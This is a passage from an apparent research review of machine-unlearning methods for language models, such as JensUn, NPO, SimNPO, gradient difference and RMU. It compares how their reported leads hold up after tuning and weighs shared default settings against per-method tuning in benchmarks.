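| Shkabrii and colleagues, occupations and majors | 2 | search over RMU's layers and other settings | no, PINT's lead held |
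| Yüce and colleagues, JensUn and three older methods | 4 | Bayesian optimisation for each | no, JensUn's lead held |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, BLADE | 8 | mostly one configuration for the older methods | unclear |

JensUn is the best example of a method that kept its lead after tuning, because another team ran the test. Singh and colleagues proposed JensUn and reported that it had a better trade-off than gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO. Yüce and colleagues tuned all four methods. When the loss of retained knowledge is subtracted from the removal, JensUn scores 88 points on TOFU, ahead of SimNPO with 63, NPO with 43 and gradient difference with 22. On RWKU the order among the older methods changes, but JensUn is still first with 49 points, followed by gradient difference with 45, which is a small gap for a single run.

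SimNPO also keeps its lead over NPO on both benchmarks in that study. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, however, SimNPO is ahead only if privacy counts toward the ranking. AltPO stays slightly ahead of NPO and IdkDPO when privacy is excluded, but Dorna and Mekala worked on both that comparison and the paper that introduced AltPO, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

NPO's lead over gradient difference is much less secure. Outside the frontier comparison by Shkabrii and colleagues, which also includes both, the two methods meet in 11 of these tuned comparisons, if each combination of model and dataset counts separately:

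- NPO is ahead in five, which are four of the six cases from Wang and colleagues (at the recommended α) and the TOFU test by Yüce and colleagues.
- Gradient difference is ahead in five, which are the other two cases from Wang and colleagues, both models on GEMMU, and RWKU.
- In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, NPO is ahead with privacy and gradient difference without it.

This even split is a reason not to assume that NPO will do better on a new task than tuned gradient difference. It doesn't mean that the two methods are equally good, because six of the cases come from one paper and NPO may have lacked a retain loss on GEMMU.

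These papers cover neither all unlearning comparisons nor a random sample of them, so they can't support a general estimate of how often a lead disappears. Researchers who study evaluation have a reason to highlight reversals, while those proposing a method have a reason to highlight leads that survive. The only direct count in the table is two changes in six cases, and it covers three closely related methods in one setting.

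### The case for shared settings

Giving every method the same settings lets anyone repeat the comparison from a short description, and it requires only one run per method. GEMMU, in contrast, needed 42 configurations per model for nine methods. Shared settings also stop researchers from tuning their own method more carefully than the others, or from choosing a configuration by its test score.

Another argument for shared settings is that they show how a method performs without tuning. A developer who can't train a retain-only model may be unable to tell which run in a search is best, so a method that works on the first attempt is useful.

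One learning rate doesn't suit every method equally well. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, comparing MaxEnt and gradient difference at any shared rate would have given repeatable but misleading results. The common default of 10⁻⁵ was itself tuned on TOFU.

Most of the benefits of shared settings are still available when each method is tuned separately. A tuned comparison is just as repeatable if it uses a published grid and a fixed selection rule. Giving every method the same number of trials limits favouritism, although 27 trials cover less of the range for a method with four important settings than for a method with two. Chew and colleagues avoid selecting on test scores by choosing configurations using only training examples. They had five training images per concept, too few to set aside a validation set, but they recommend one for larger benchmarks.

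Dorna and colleagues, by contrast, accept selection by test score. Because an unlearning request names the exact data to remove, they consider it legitimate to check and refine the model on that data before release. This argument is reasonable for a fixed list of documents but weaker for concepts, because a model that no longer recognises five photographs of a tower may still recognise a sixth.

To measure performance without tuning, a benchmark should run each method at its recommended settings, fixed before the test. This is possible for methods with stable defaults, but published values of RMU's steering coefficient range from 0.161 to 1,000, so its result would depend mainly on which paper's value the benchmark used.
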